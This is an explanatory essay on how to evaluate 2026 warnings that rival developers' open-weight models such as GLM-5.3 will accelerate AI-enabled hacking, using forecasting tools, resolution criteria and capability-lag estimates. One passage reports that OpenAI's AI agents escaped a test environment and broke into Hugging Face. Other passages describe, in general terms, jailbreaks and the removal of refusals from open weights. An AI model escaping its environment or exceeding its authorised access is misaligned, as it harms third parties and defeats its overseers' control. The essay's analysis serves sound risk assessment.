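# How to assess warnings that rival AI developers will release models that enable misuse

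## What AI developers have warned about one another's releases

AI developers sometimes warn the public that a competitor's next model will make it easier to do serious harm. Many of the warnings of 2026 concern hacking. On 17 August, Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in *The Defender's Window* that various companies had already released models that anyone could download and whose hacking abilities were only a few months behind the best in existence. He wrote that another, due at the end of August, "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape."

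Brockman published the post on a personal blog, for the people who defend companies' computer systems. It named no rival, but *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, pointed out that the link in that passage led to the launch page of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. (That article dates the post to 17 August; The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* dates it a day earlier.) Most of the rest of the post is advice, with ten steps for security teams. Several steps use OpenAI's own products, though Brockman adds that competitors' tools are worth evaluating too. The urgency came from an embarrassing incident in July, when OpenAI's own models broke into another company's systems. Brockman conceded that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do.

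### Open weights, closed models and exploits

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds to any input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access to the model, so every request passes through computers the developer controls. OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic keep their frontier models (the most capable at a given time) closed, while Z.ai publishes the weights of its best models.

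Whether a model is open-weight matters for misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm. OpenAI describes its safeguards against misuse as layers. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, controls who gets access, monitors use, and runs systems to detect and block attackers. Only the trained refusals are part of the weights. The other safeguards require a company that runs the model for its users, and people can run an open-weight model without one. A source in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explained that an attacker can run such a model locally, retrain it against particular targets, and strip out the refusals without any provider seeing it.

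People misuse closed models too. OpenAI admits that no system can fully prevent misuse without badly hurting defensive work, and criminals trade stolen access keys and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that with an open-weight model, criminals no longer need to buy either.

Releasing a model's weights also limits what anyone can do afterwards. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the Trump administration effectively forced Anthropic's closed model Fable off the market for most of June 2026. No government could have done the same to an open-weight model, because the copies would already be on other people's machines. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed about 410,000 downloads by early September and listed 37 compressed versions. Those copies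 would still work if Z.ai deleted the page. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that the company acknowledged it could not control how people used or changed the model once the weights were public.

GLM-5.3 is free to download but not free to run. Its 753 billion parameters take up roughly 750 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, far more than a home computer has. Attackers with little money would have to rent hardware or use a compressed version.

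A vulnerability is a flaw in software, and an exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses the flaw to do something the software's owner does not allow. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, an attacker needs both, and a model may be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6 percent of discovered vulnerabilities, according to *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security. A warning that a model "finds thousands of vulnerabilities" is therefore weaker than it sounds, and weaker than a warning that it builds exploits by itself.

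### April to September 2026

That second ability alarmed Anthropic in the spring. Before announcing its model Mythos, the company privately told senior American officials that the model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Fortune had meanwhile obtained a draft blog post in which Anthropic described Mythos as the forerunner of a wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond.

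On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to a group of large technology and finance firms, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws first. The model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software that runs most of the world's servers, into an exploit that gave an ordinary user complete control of the machine. Anthropic researchers say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that this ability to assemble complete attacks was one of the main reasons for holding the model back.

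Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) warns that, given the rate of progress, "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", potentially beyond developers committed to deploying them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Anthropic named no rival and gave no date. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a rough timeline on 5 May, guessing that other AI labs were one to three months behind and Chinese models "maybe six to 12 months behind", Fortune (2026) reported.

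Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model and found it the most capable open-weight model at hacking to date. On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand) told business leaders in *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) that they expected frontier models to transform both attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

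*AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed days later that its models had carried it out.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Brockman's post followed within three days. On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published a joint letter. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense* predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months", and it also named no developer. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*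 (2026) summarized the message that day as months to prepare. Z.ai's two weeks ended on 28 August, and the weights went up on Hugging Face at about that time.

On 8 September the NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, joined the FBI and the cyber agency CISA in accusing AI companies based in China of large-scale "distillation", which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's model. On 14 September Brockman returned to the subject in a Bloomberg podcast. According to Exame's *Precisamos levar os riscos a sério* (2026), Brockman said that today's models could get into a company's production systems and that many models would have that kind of ability, perhaps within six months.

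### Four claims in one warning

It is easy to read Brockman's sentence as a single prediction. It runs together at least four claims, and the evidence for one may be worthless for the next:

1. A rival will release a certain model.
2. The model will be able to do the dangerous thing.
3. The safeguards on it will fail, or there will be none.
4. People will use it to do harm that they would not otherwise have done.

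The Next Web described Brockman's warning as "a specific, dated prediction", but that is true only of the part about the release. Brockman was repeating a timetable that Z.ai had already published, so the appearance of the weights on time showed that Z.ai kept to its schedule and was little evidence of Brockman's foresight. The release of the weights at the end of August is the one that matters for misuse, but it was not when GLM-5.3 first became available. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, Z.ai had been selling subscription access to the model since the day it was announced.

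Brockman described open-weight models as a group as "only a few months behind the frontier" without specifying which skills he meant, but the gap depends on the skill. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 had caught up with the best American models at finding known flaws but was well behind them at building exploits. Amodei's guess in May was only about capability, so a Chinese developer could match Mythos within his 12 months and still choose not to release the weights.

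Brockman doesn't mention safeguards on the rival's model, so readers have to infer the claim about them from the previous sentence, which explains that OpenAI gives its strongest hacking capabilities only to defenders it trusts. Anthropic was more explicit in April, when it worried about developers less committed to safety. For a closed rival, the claim would be that users will get around the refusals and monitoring, and outsiders could look for cases of this. For an open-weight rival, there is little to predict, because there is no monitoring and the only uncertainty is how much work it takes to remove the refusals.

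The warnings are vaguest about harm, which is the main concern. To "accelerate the threat landscape" could mean more attacks, faster attacks, or attacks on victims who were previously ignored. Brockman gives no number and no date by which the acceleration should show. He presents the July break-in as a glimpse of what a typical attacker will soon be able to do. It is impressive evidence about capability, but it involved closed models acting on their own inside a company with enormous computing resources, with no criminals or open weights. It doesn't show whether criminals will get comparable results from a weaker model on rented hardware.

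The warning may still be right, and someone could have good grounds for accepting all four claims. But the early claims are easy to check and the last is hard, so confidence in the early ones makes people too confident in the last.

### Who gives the warnings, and when outsiders must judge them

Developers warn about their rivals, usually without naming them, and sometimes about their own models. Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3 in its 14 August announcement, so it and Brockman agreed at least that the model deserved caution. Officials tend to speak about the whole field. AISI, for instance, describes the time that defenders with access to the best closed systems have before similar abilities may become available without the same safeguards.

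Independent analysts disagree. Just Security's contributors argue that restricting Mythos only buys time, because Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, and that safeguards work as a strategy only if they cover every model with the dangerous ability, including open-weight ones. The security analyst Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks the attention went to the wrong model. Mythos ran on private servers under round-the-clock monitoring, whereas anyone could get GLM-5.2, and Saxe expects a market of ready-made tools to grow around it that removes the technical obstacles for attackers. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* disputes the alarm over open-weight models, though less confidently than its title suggests. It acknowledges large uncertainty about how bad the state of cybersecurity is,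 and about how much defenders can repair during the months when they have a model like Mythos and attackers do not.

The number of warnings is a poor guide to the amount of evidence behind them, because several may be based on the same few observations. Anthropic had briefed senior American officials before April. AISI says that the jumps it saw that month in two closed models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, prompted international warnings. According to Brockman, the companies behind the August letter had talked among themselves before they published it.

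Outsiders who wait to see whether a warning is right may act too late. Eleven days separated Brockman's post from the end of Z.ai's delay, and in that time a hospital or bank had to decide whether to drop other work and start patching. Governments also have little time. Forlini reported in July that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on the most advanced Chinese models, but a ban on downloading weights achieves little once they have spread. Outsiders can tell the same day whether a release happened, and testers can say something about capability within weeks, but harm may take months to show, and victims often cannot tell what tools an attacker used. If a warning leads organisations to patch in time and few attacks succeed, the forecast will look like a false alarm.

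Believing every warning also has drawbacks. During the July attack, Hugging Face first tried to defend itself with an American model, but the model's restrictions on hacking topics made it useless for the job, so Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. A rule keeping GLM-5.2 off the internet would have left the defenders without it. Past warnings don't support a blanket policy in either direction. Interconnects recalls that many people expected text models to become dangerous through disinformation somewhere between OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023), and that this did not happen when they expected. The feared harm from image models did occur, and anyone can now use easily found open-weight models to make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

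## Turning a warning into a forecast that can be checked

Brockman's prediction that GLM-5.3 "seems likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape" can't turn out to be wrong. It has no number or deadline, and "threat landscape" is undefined and could mean, for example, the money victims lose or the number of people able to carry out attacks. It also has no threshold for what counts as a significant acceleration. Cybercrime losses were already rising before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so "accelerate" has to mean that things get worse faster than they would have without the model, and Brockman doesn't estimate how fast that would have been.

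FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from a company that makes forecasting software, gives a simpler example of the same fault. "Will Waymo expand to London?" has no clear answer, because "expand" could mean that the driverless taxi company issues a press release, gets a testing permit or carries a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart. "Accelerate" is harder to check, since people can at least see whether Waymo is carrying paying passengers in London.

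People also disagree about what "likely" means. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people assigned a percentage to each of 19 phrases. In the analysis by Thimons (2026), *Tidy Tuesday*, the median answer for "likely" was 75 percent, and the middle 80 percent of answers ranged from 60 to 85 percent. For "realistic possibility" that range was 25 to 80 percent, although British officials define the phrase as a 40 to 50 percent chance. Most participants were educated native English speakers, so the general public may interpret the words differently.

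Readers interpret a verbal probability more accurately when its numerical range is printed beside it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the analysts had in mind. They measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range for the phrase. (If someone answers 1 to 15 percent and the official range is 5 to 20, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53 percent.) The overlap averaged 32 percent for readers who saw only the words and 66 percent for readers who saw the range in brackets after the phrase. A link to a table of definitions made little difference.

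A warning needs a date as well as a clear probability before it can be checked. OpenAI wrote in a cybersecurity plan that AI with advanced hacking skills "almost certainly will" become available worldwide. People agree fairly well about what "almost certain" means, and most of Kucharski's participants put it between 90 and 99 percent. But OpenAI's prediction has no date, so it can't be proved wrong however long we wait.

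### The chain of events

The claims inside Brockman's warning depend on one another, and it helps to split the one about harm in two, because criminals may take up a model without doing more damage than they did before. That makes five events: Z.ai releases the weights by a certain date (R), the model reaches a stated capability (C), its safeguards fail or someone removes them (S), malicious actors adopt it (A), and harm exceeds the existing trend (H). The probability that all five happen is

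P(R and C and S and A and H) = P(R) × P(C | R) × P(S | R, C) × P(A | R, C, S) × P(H | R, C, S, A)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The figures below are illustrative. They show the arithmetic and are not estimates of the real risk.

| Event | Probability, given the events above it | Probability of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai releases the weights on time | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The model reaches the stated capability | 0.8 | 0.76 |
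| Its safeguards fail or someone removes them | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Malicious actors adopt it | 0.6 | 0.43 |
| Harm exceeds the existing trend | 0.3 | 0.13 |

The whole chain has a probability of about 0.13, although each of the first four events is more likely than not. This rises only to 0.14 once the weights appear, and to 0.18 if testers then confirm the capability and somebody removes the refusals. Doubling the probability of the last event from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the result. Two people who disagree about the warning should therefore spend their time on adoption and harm, even though release and capability are easier to argue about.

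Each probability in the forecast has to be conditional on the earlier steps. Few criminals might use Z.ai's models today, but the figure to multiply is the chance that they would adopt one that is free, capable and stripped of its refusals.

Multiplying probabilities can also mislead. Someone who splits a story into ten steps and cautiously gives each a probability of 0.9 ends up at 0.35, perhaps only because they used so many steps. The chain also covers only one route to harm through one model. If rivals released five such models in a year, each with an independent 0.13 chance of leading to harm above the trend, the chance that at least one did so would be about 0.5. (Real releases are not independent, since weak defences would help attackers with all of them.) So a person can doubt the warning about GLM-5.3 and still expect harm from open-weight models in general.

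A forecaster can start from the base rate, which is how often similar events have happened in comparable past cases. The base rate for the removal of safeguards is high. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a consistent pattern in which users download an open-weight model, train away its refusals and upload the result. He says that a search of Hugging Face turns up 15,000 such models and that the retraining costs a few thousand dollars at most. A forecast of 0.95 that users will remove an open-weight model's safeguards is therefore easy to defend.

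Warnings about harm are harder to turn into useful forecasts, because some harms are already growing. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27 percent a year. A forecast that losses will rise is therefore nearly worthless. A forecast that they will rise well past $27 billion in 2026, the level they would reach if the trend continued, is somewhat informative.

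The worst harms may have no comparable past cases to count. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls inferring future risks only from past ones "the Lucretius problem", and proposes that analysts systematically write and refine scenarios of catastrophe. These scenarios can reveal steps or routes to harm that a forecaster has overlooked, but they don't show how often such events happen, so any probability given to an unprecedented event is still a judgement.

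### Brockman's warning as four questions

To make each link checkable, a forecaster needs a resolution criterion, a rule set in advance for which observations make the forecast count as right or wrong. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the forecasting website Metaculus, borrows the psychologist Philip Tetlock's test of whether a clairvoyant, given the question, could state definitively how it came out. The question of whether GLM-5.3 accelerated the threat landscape fails this test, because even a clairvoyant who had seen every attack of 2027 could not answer it.

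Ordinary words make forecasts hard to check more often than people expect. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about whether a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for less than $100. By the end of 2021, it was unclear what counted as "regularly", "sell" or "restaurant", and the two sides needed an arbiter.

Someone could have rewritten Brockman's warning on 17 August as these four questions:

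1. Will Z.ai publish the full weights of GLM-5.3 on Hugging Face, for anyone to download, by 23:59 UTC on 31 August 2026? The model's page on Hugging Face settles the matter, and a smaller version of the model does not count.
2. Will the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or AISI publish, by 31 December 2026, test results that put GLM-5.3's hacking ability level with or above that of any closed American model released after 31 March 2026? If neither publishes a comparison, the question is void.
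3. Will the FBI, CISA or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre publish a report, by 28 February 2027, that identifies GLM-5.3 or a modified copy as a tool attackers used to break into at least three organisations?
4. Will the FBI's annual report on internet crime, if it appears by 30 June 2027, put total losses for 2026 above $31 billion?

The answer to the first question was yes, and Z.ai deserves most of the credit, for the reasons already given. None of the questions covers safeguards because almost everyone would have given the same answer.

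The second question replaces "only a few months behind the frontier" with "less than five months behind". Brockman might have preferred a different cutoff, but readers can see which one was used. The data source is realistic. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out 22 days after that model and put its hacking ability on par with that of Opus 4.6, a closed Anthropic model released four months earlier. AISI tests models on narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty and on simulated networks where the model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

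The clause about a void question guards against a known problem. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a case in which forecasters had to say whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. The Forecasting Research Institute had a similar near miss after asking its panel when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The American government's June order against Anthropic's Fable came days after the survey closed, but it did not count because Fable was already out. Tight rules sometimes give an answer that feels wrong, but they prevent anyone from choosing the answer afterwards.

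Victims often can't identify an attacker's tools, so a "no" on the third question might only mean that nobody found out. No wording can fix this, so the headline should be "Will an agency report that attackers used GLM-5.3?" rather than "Will attackers use GLM-5.3?" Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* requires that the headline not make a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

The $31 billion in the fourth question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026. The median expert expected reported losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and $31 billion if it progressed rapidly. The FBI's total includes a great deal of fraud, and many of the experts expected deception, such as deepfakes and personalised messages, to drive the increase. Criminals can use open-weight models for this too, and an analyst told Axios that they could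 have GLM-5.2 write phishing emails and fraud scripts. Brockman's post, however, is about flaws in software, and the weights were public for only the last four months of the year. A "yes" would show that losses had exceeded the trend but not why, so the fourth question provides the weakest evidence of the set about this model. Anyone who wants to defend the original warning can propose a better measure, provided they do so before the figures come out.

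### Scoring the answers

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose one person reads the whole warning as a 0.8 chance of harm above the trend, and another works through the chain and gets 0.13.

| Forecast | Score if the harm happens | Score if it does not |
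|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |
| 0.13 | (0.13 − 1)² = 0.76 | (0.13 − 0)² = 0.02 |

Someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a confident forecaster can do much worse than one who knows nothing.

Because the error is squared, forecasters get their best expected score by announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but announces p, their expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 0.13 but publicly says 0.8 to get attention should expect a score of 0.56 instead of 0.11.

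A single outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If the harm happened, a forecast of 0.13 would look wrong, but events with that probability happen about one time in eight. Telling good forecasters from slightly worse ones takes many questions. If the true chance is always 0.7, a forecaster who always says 0.7 beats one who always says 0.6 by an average of only 0.01 a question. It takes more than 300 independent questions for that lead to reach twice its standard error, and no AI executive issues that many warnings. Splitting each warning into parts produces more scores, though the parts of one warning are not independent.

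### The Belfer Center's predictions

A few researchers have tried to state their warnings so that events could refute them. In October 2026 the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard Kennedy School, published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work back to the causes, in this case mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments. The study ends with nine predictions that the researchers call falsifiable, along with two invented scenarios.

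The nine questions concern how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack may occur, so nobody can score the answers unless such an attack happens. That single event would settle all nine, so good scores on them would be weaker evidence of skill than good scores on nine unrelated questions.

Casper defined the event to the Harvard Gazette as a terrorist incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, thresholds close to those in some AI laws. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about any AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and its median expert gave a 62 percent chance of one by 2050. That number can't be used for Casper's event, which has a damage threshold a hundred times lower and must be terrorism.

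Casper made two predictions in the interview that are worth holding to the same standards. One is that a very large incident will "probably" come from an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. The event is clear, but "poorly safeguarded" is vague. After an attack with a closed model, almost anyone would call its safeguards poor because the attack got through, so nothing could refute the prediction. Casper lists safeguards for closed models that resemble OpenAI's layers, and adds filtering hazardous research out of the training data. A closed model could count as well safeguarded if its developer had documented everything on that list before the attack. An attack with such a model would then refute the prediction. The prediction also needs a rule for what counts as "AI-enabled". Casper mentions an attack in India in which people had consulted models about making compounds such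 as ricin, but consulting a model does not mean that it enabled the attack.

The other prediction is that "we might be able to expect" an open-weight system with the hacking ability of Mythos or GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, "by around Christmas". It follows from Casper's view that open models stay about six months behind closed ones. It is much closer to a proper forecast because it includes a comparison and an approximate date. But it doesn't specify a test for equal ability or choose between the two models, which may not be equally hard to match. "Might" is also a weak word. In Kucharski's quiz, the median probability given for "might happen" was 40 percent. The prediction would be a proper forecast if it had a deadline of 31 December, an AISI or CAISI comparison as the source, and a percentage in place of "might".

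### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Someone could object that Brockman was trying to get people to act rather than to forecast accurately. Casper likewise said that the pre-mortem was partly an attempt to help prevent the attack it describes. If a warning prevents the attack it predicts, its author gets a bad Brier score even though the warning was useful.

A conditional forecast deals with part of this. The forecaster gives one probability of harm if defenders do no more than now, and another if they do a stated amount more. In the illustrative chain, the first four events together have a probability of 0.43. Suppose the last step has a probability of 0.3 if defenders carry on as they are and 0.1 if they work through their backlog of known flaws. The chance of harm is then 0.13 without the extra work and 0.04 with it. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 70 percent chance that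 defenders will respond, the overall probability is 0.7 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.13, or about 0.07. The warning and the forecast no longer conflict, because the forecaster can publish 0.07 as the prediction and the gap between 0.13 and 0.04 as the reason to act. Even small probabilities can justify acting. If these were a single bank's chances of a ruinous break-in, patching would be worth any cost below about 9 percent of the loss.

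The worst limit of conditional forecasts is that only one of the conditions comes true. If defenders do respond, nobody can check whether 0.13 was right for the case in which they don't. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey has the same problem over a longer period. Its median expert expects reported cybercrime losses in 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. At most one of these figures can be checked, and neither can if progress falls somewhere in between.

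The condition also needs its own resolution criterion. "No more than now" could refer to spending, staff or how quickly organisations install fixes, and security teams do a little more each year even without a warning. Unless the forecaster picks a measure beforehand, they can explain any year without the predicted misuse by saying that defenders listened.

A conditional probability also doesn't measure the effect of defence. Organisations tend to spend more on security when attacks are getting worse, so the years with the most defence may also be the years with the most harm, even if all the defence helped. Comparing organisations that patched within two weeks of a warning with similar ones that didn't would be better, because both groups would be observed over the same months. This still wouldn't be a clean experiment, because organisations that patch quickly are probably better run in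 other ways.

Better defence can explain why a prediction failed only at the last part of the chain, and perhaps partly at adoption, if criminals lose interest in a tool that no longer gets them into systems. It doesn't affect whether a rival publishes its weights or how the model performs in a government test. For example, if GLM-5.3 had turned out to be far behind the models Brockman had in mind, patching by hospitals would not have been the reason.

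## Estimating how soon rivals will match a capability

Brockman's phrase "only a few months behind the frontier" is an estimate of capability lag, the time between a model's release and the release of a rival that does equally well on the same tests. Outsiders can calculate the lag between existing models. Predicting when a rival will match the newest model is harder, because the forecaster has to assume that rivals will take about as long as they did last time.

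### How to calculate a lag

Testers choose a set of tasks and run every model on it under the same limits. They look for the earliest closed model that scored as well as the open-weight one, then calculate the time between the two release dates.

In July 2026, the British testers used this method in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They gave models 70 short hacking tasks, such as exploiting a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen tasks needed only a general technical background, 25 needed one to three years of security experience, 19 needed three to ten years, and 8 needed more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at all four levels. Anthropic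 released Opus 4.6 on 5 February and Z.ai published GLM-5.2 on 16 June, a lag of 131 days, or 4.3 months.

AISI also tested the models in simulated company networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines, and taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released on 24 November 2025, so the lag was 6.7 months. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks. A model may also stall because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going, and the step count doesn't distinguish the two.

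The two results give AISI's headline range of 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. The gap on these tasks has probably narrowed, though the ranges overlap and the 2026 figure comes from only two open-weight models. The true lag could be slightly shorter than measured, because the testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. The lag also doesn't account for price. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12.

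The estimated lag can change a great deal depending on which models are counted as equal. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of general capability, on which the open-weight Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. The first closed model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153.5, released on 18 November 2025, which makes the lag five months. But OpenAI's GPT-5 had already scored 150.0 on 7 August 2025, and Epoch's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148.4 to 159.3. A tester could reasonably call Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5 equal, and the lag would then be 8.4 months.

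The estimate depends just as much on the choice of tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, published by SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to measure all models in history with one set of benchmarks. People design a benchmark to separate the models of its time, but developers improve on it until nearly all models get top marks and the scores no longer separate them. On Z.ai's model card, for example, GLM-5.3 scores 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8 for Anthropic's Fable 5. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, so these scores are weak evidence for the lag of about two months that they would suggest. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in building a working exploit, GLM-5.3 scores 54.4 and Fable 5 scores 78.0. GLM-5.3 had not caught up on that skill, so its lag can't be calculated yet.

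### Why the estimates differ

Several other groups have estimated the lag. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, compared GLM-5.2 with American models on hacking alone and on all its tests. CAISI (2026) had earlier measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, from another Chinese company, on all its tests. Lyptus Research estimated how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model completes half the time, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. In May, Epoch AI published an average lag for general capability. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave Epoch's estimate for hacking.

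| Tester | Skill | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| CAISI | All skills tested | GLM-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI | All skills tested | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Lyptus Research | Hacking | Open models as a group | 5.7 |
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 |
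| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

A rival's lag varies partly with the skill and partly with the model. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to a February model at hacking but to a December model overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind on CAISI's tests, although AISI put it only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

Epoch's two figures seem to contradict CAISI's, because Epoch's lag is longer for hacking than for general ability. Much of that depends on when the count ends. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on Epoch's hacking index of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 and 165 for Mythos Preview. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the closed frontier passed 160 between those dates. The lag from then is 6.3 to 7.4 months if counted to 16 October, when Epoch published the estimate, but 4.7 to 5.8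 months if counted to about 28 August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

Both counts are legitimate. The count to the present gives the age of the best hacking ability that anyone can download, so it grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. Forecasters need the count from release to release, which shows how long a lead lasted. On that basis, Epoch's hacking figure is only a month or two longer than its general figure of four months. That difference is small given that, as Mantell and Stewart warn, some scores come from only a few tests.

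Estimates can also look more independent than they are. Shayne Longpre, who researches AI policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that the gap was about three to six months, but was citing Epoch AI's work. Epoch's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for general capability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Anyone quoting "three to six months" today may be repeating a figure that is a year old.

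### Where the count starts

The starting date can change the estimated lag more than the choice of tester. Suppose GLM-5.3 did match Mythos Preview, which is generous given the scores above. The lag could still be counted from when Anthropic finished the model, used it internally, showed it to partners or sold a version of it, all of which happened at different times.

| Starting point | Date | Months until GLM-5.3's weights appeared |
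|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview ready for use inside Anthropic | late February | about 6 |
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to selected defenders | 7 April | 4.7 |
| Fable 5, a model of the same class, goes on general sale | 9 June | 2.6 |

The February date comes from *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that cites Anthropic's documentation. Counting from February shows how far ahead Anthropic's researchers were. Counting from April shows how long defenders had to prepare, and counting from June shows how long the public had access to such a model before it became free to download.

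A developer that wants to look far ahead can exaggerate its lead by counting from the day it had a model in-house, while one that wants to alarm people about a rival can shrink the lead by counting from the day the public could buy the model. Anyone quoting a lag should therefore give both dates.

### What could make the next gap different

A past lag is a good guide only if the frontier advances steadily, and in April it didn't. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. If open-weight models had stayed 4.3 months behind the old trend, they would have needed 4.3 + 7 = 11.3 months to reach Mythos Preview's level, which would put the match in mid-March 2027. Epoch's interval gives a range of November 2026 to September 2027.

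AISI gave a similar caution about its own study. Its latest matched pairs involved closed models from February or earlier, so they did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. All calculations of this kind share the problem because they include only gaps that rivals have closed, and the gap that worries people most is usually still open.

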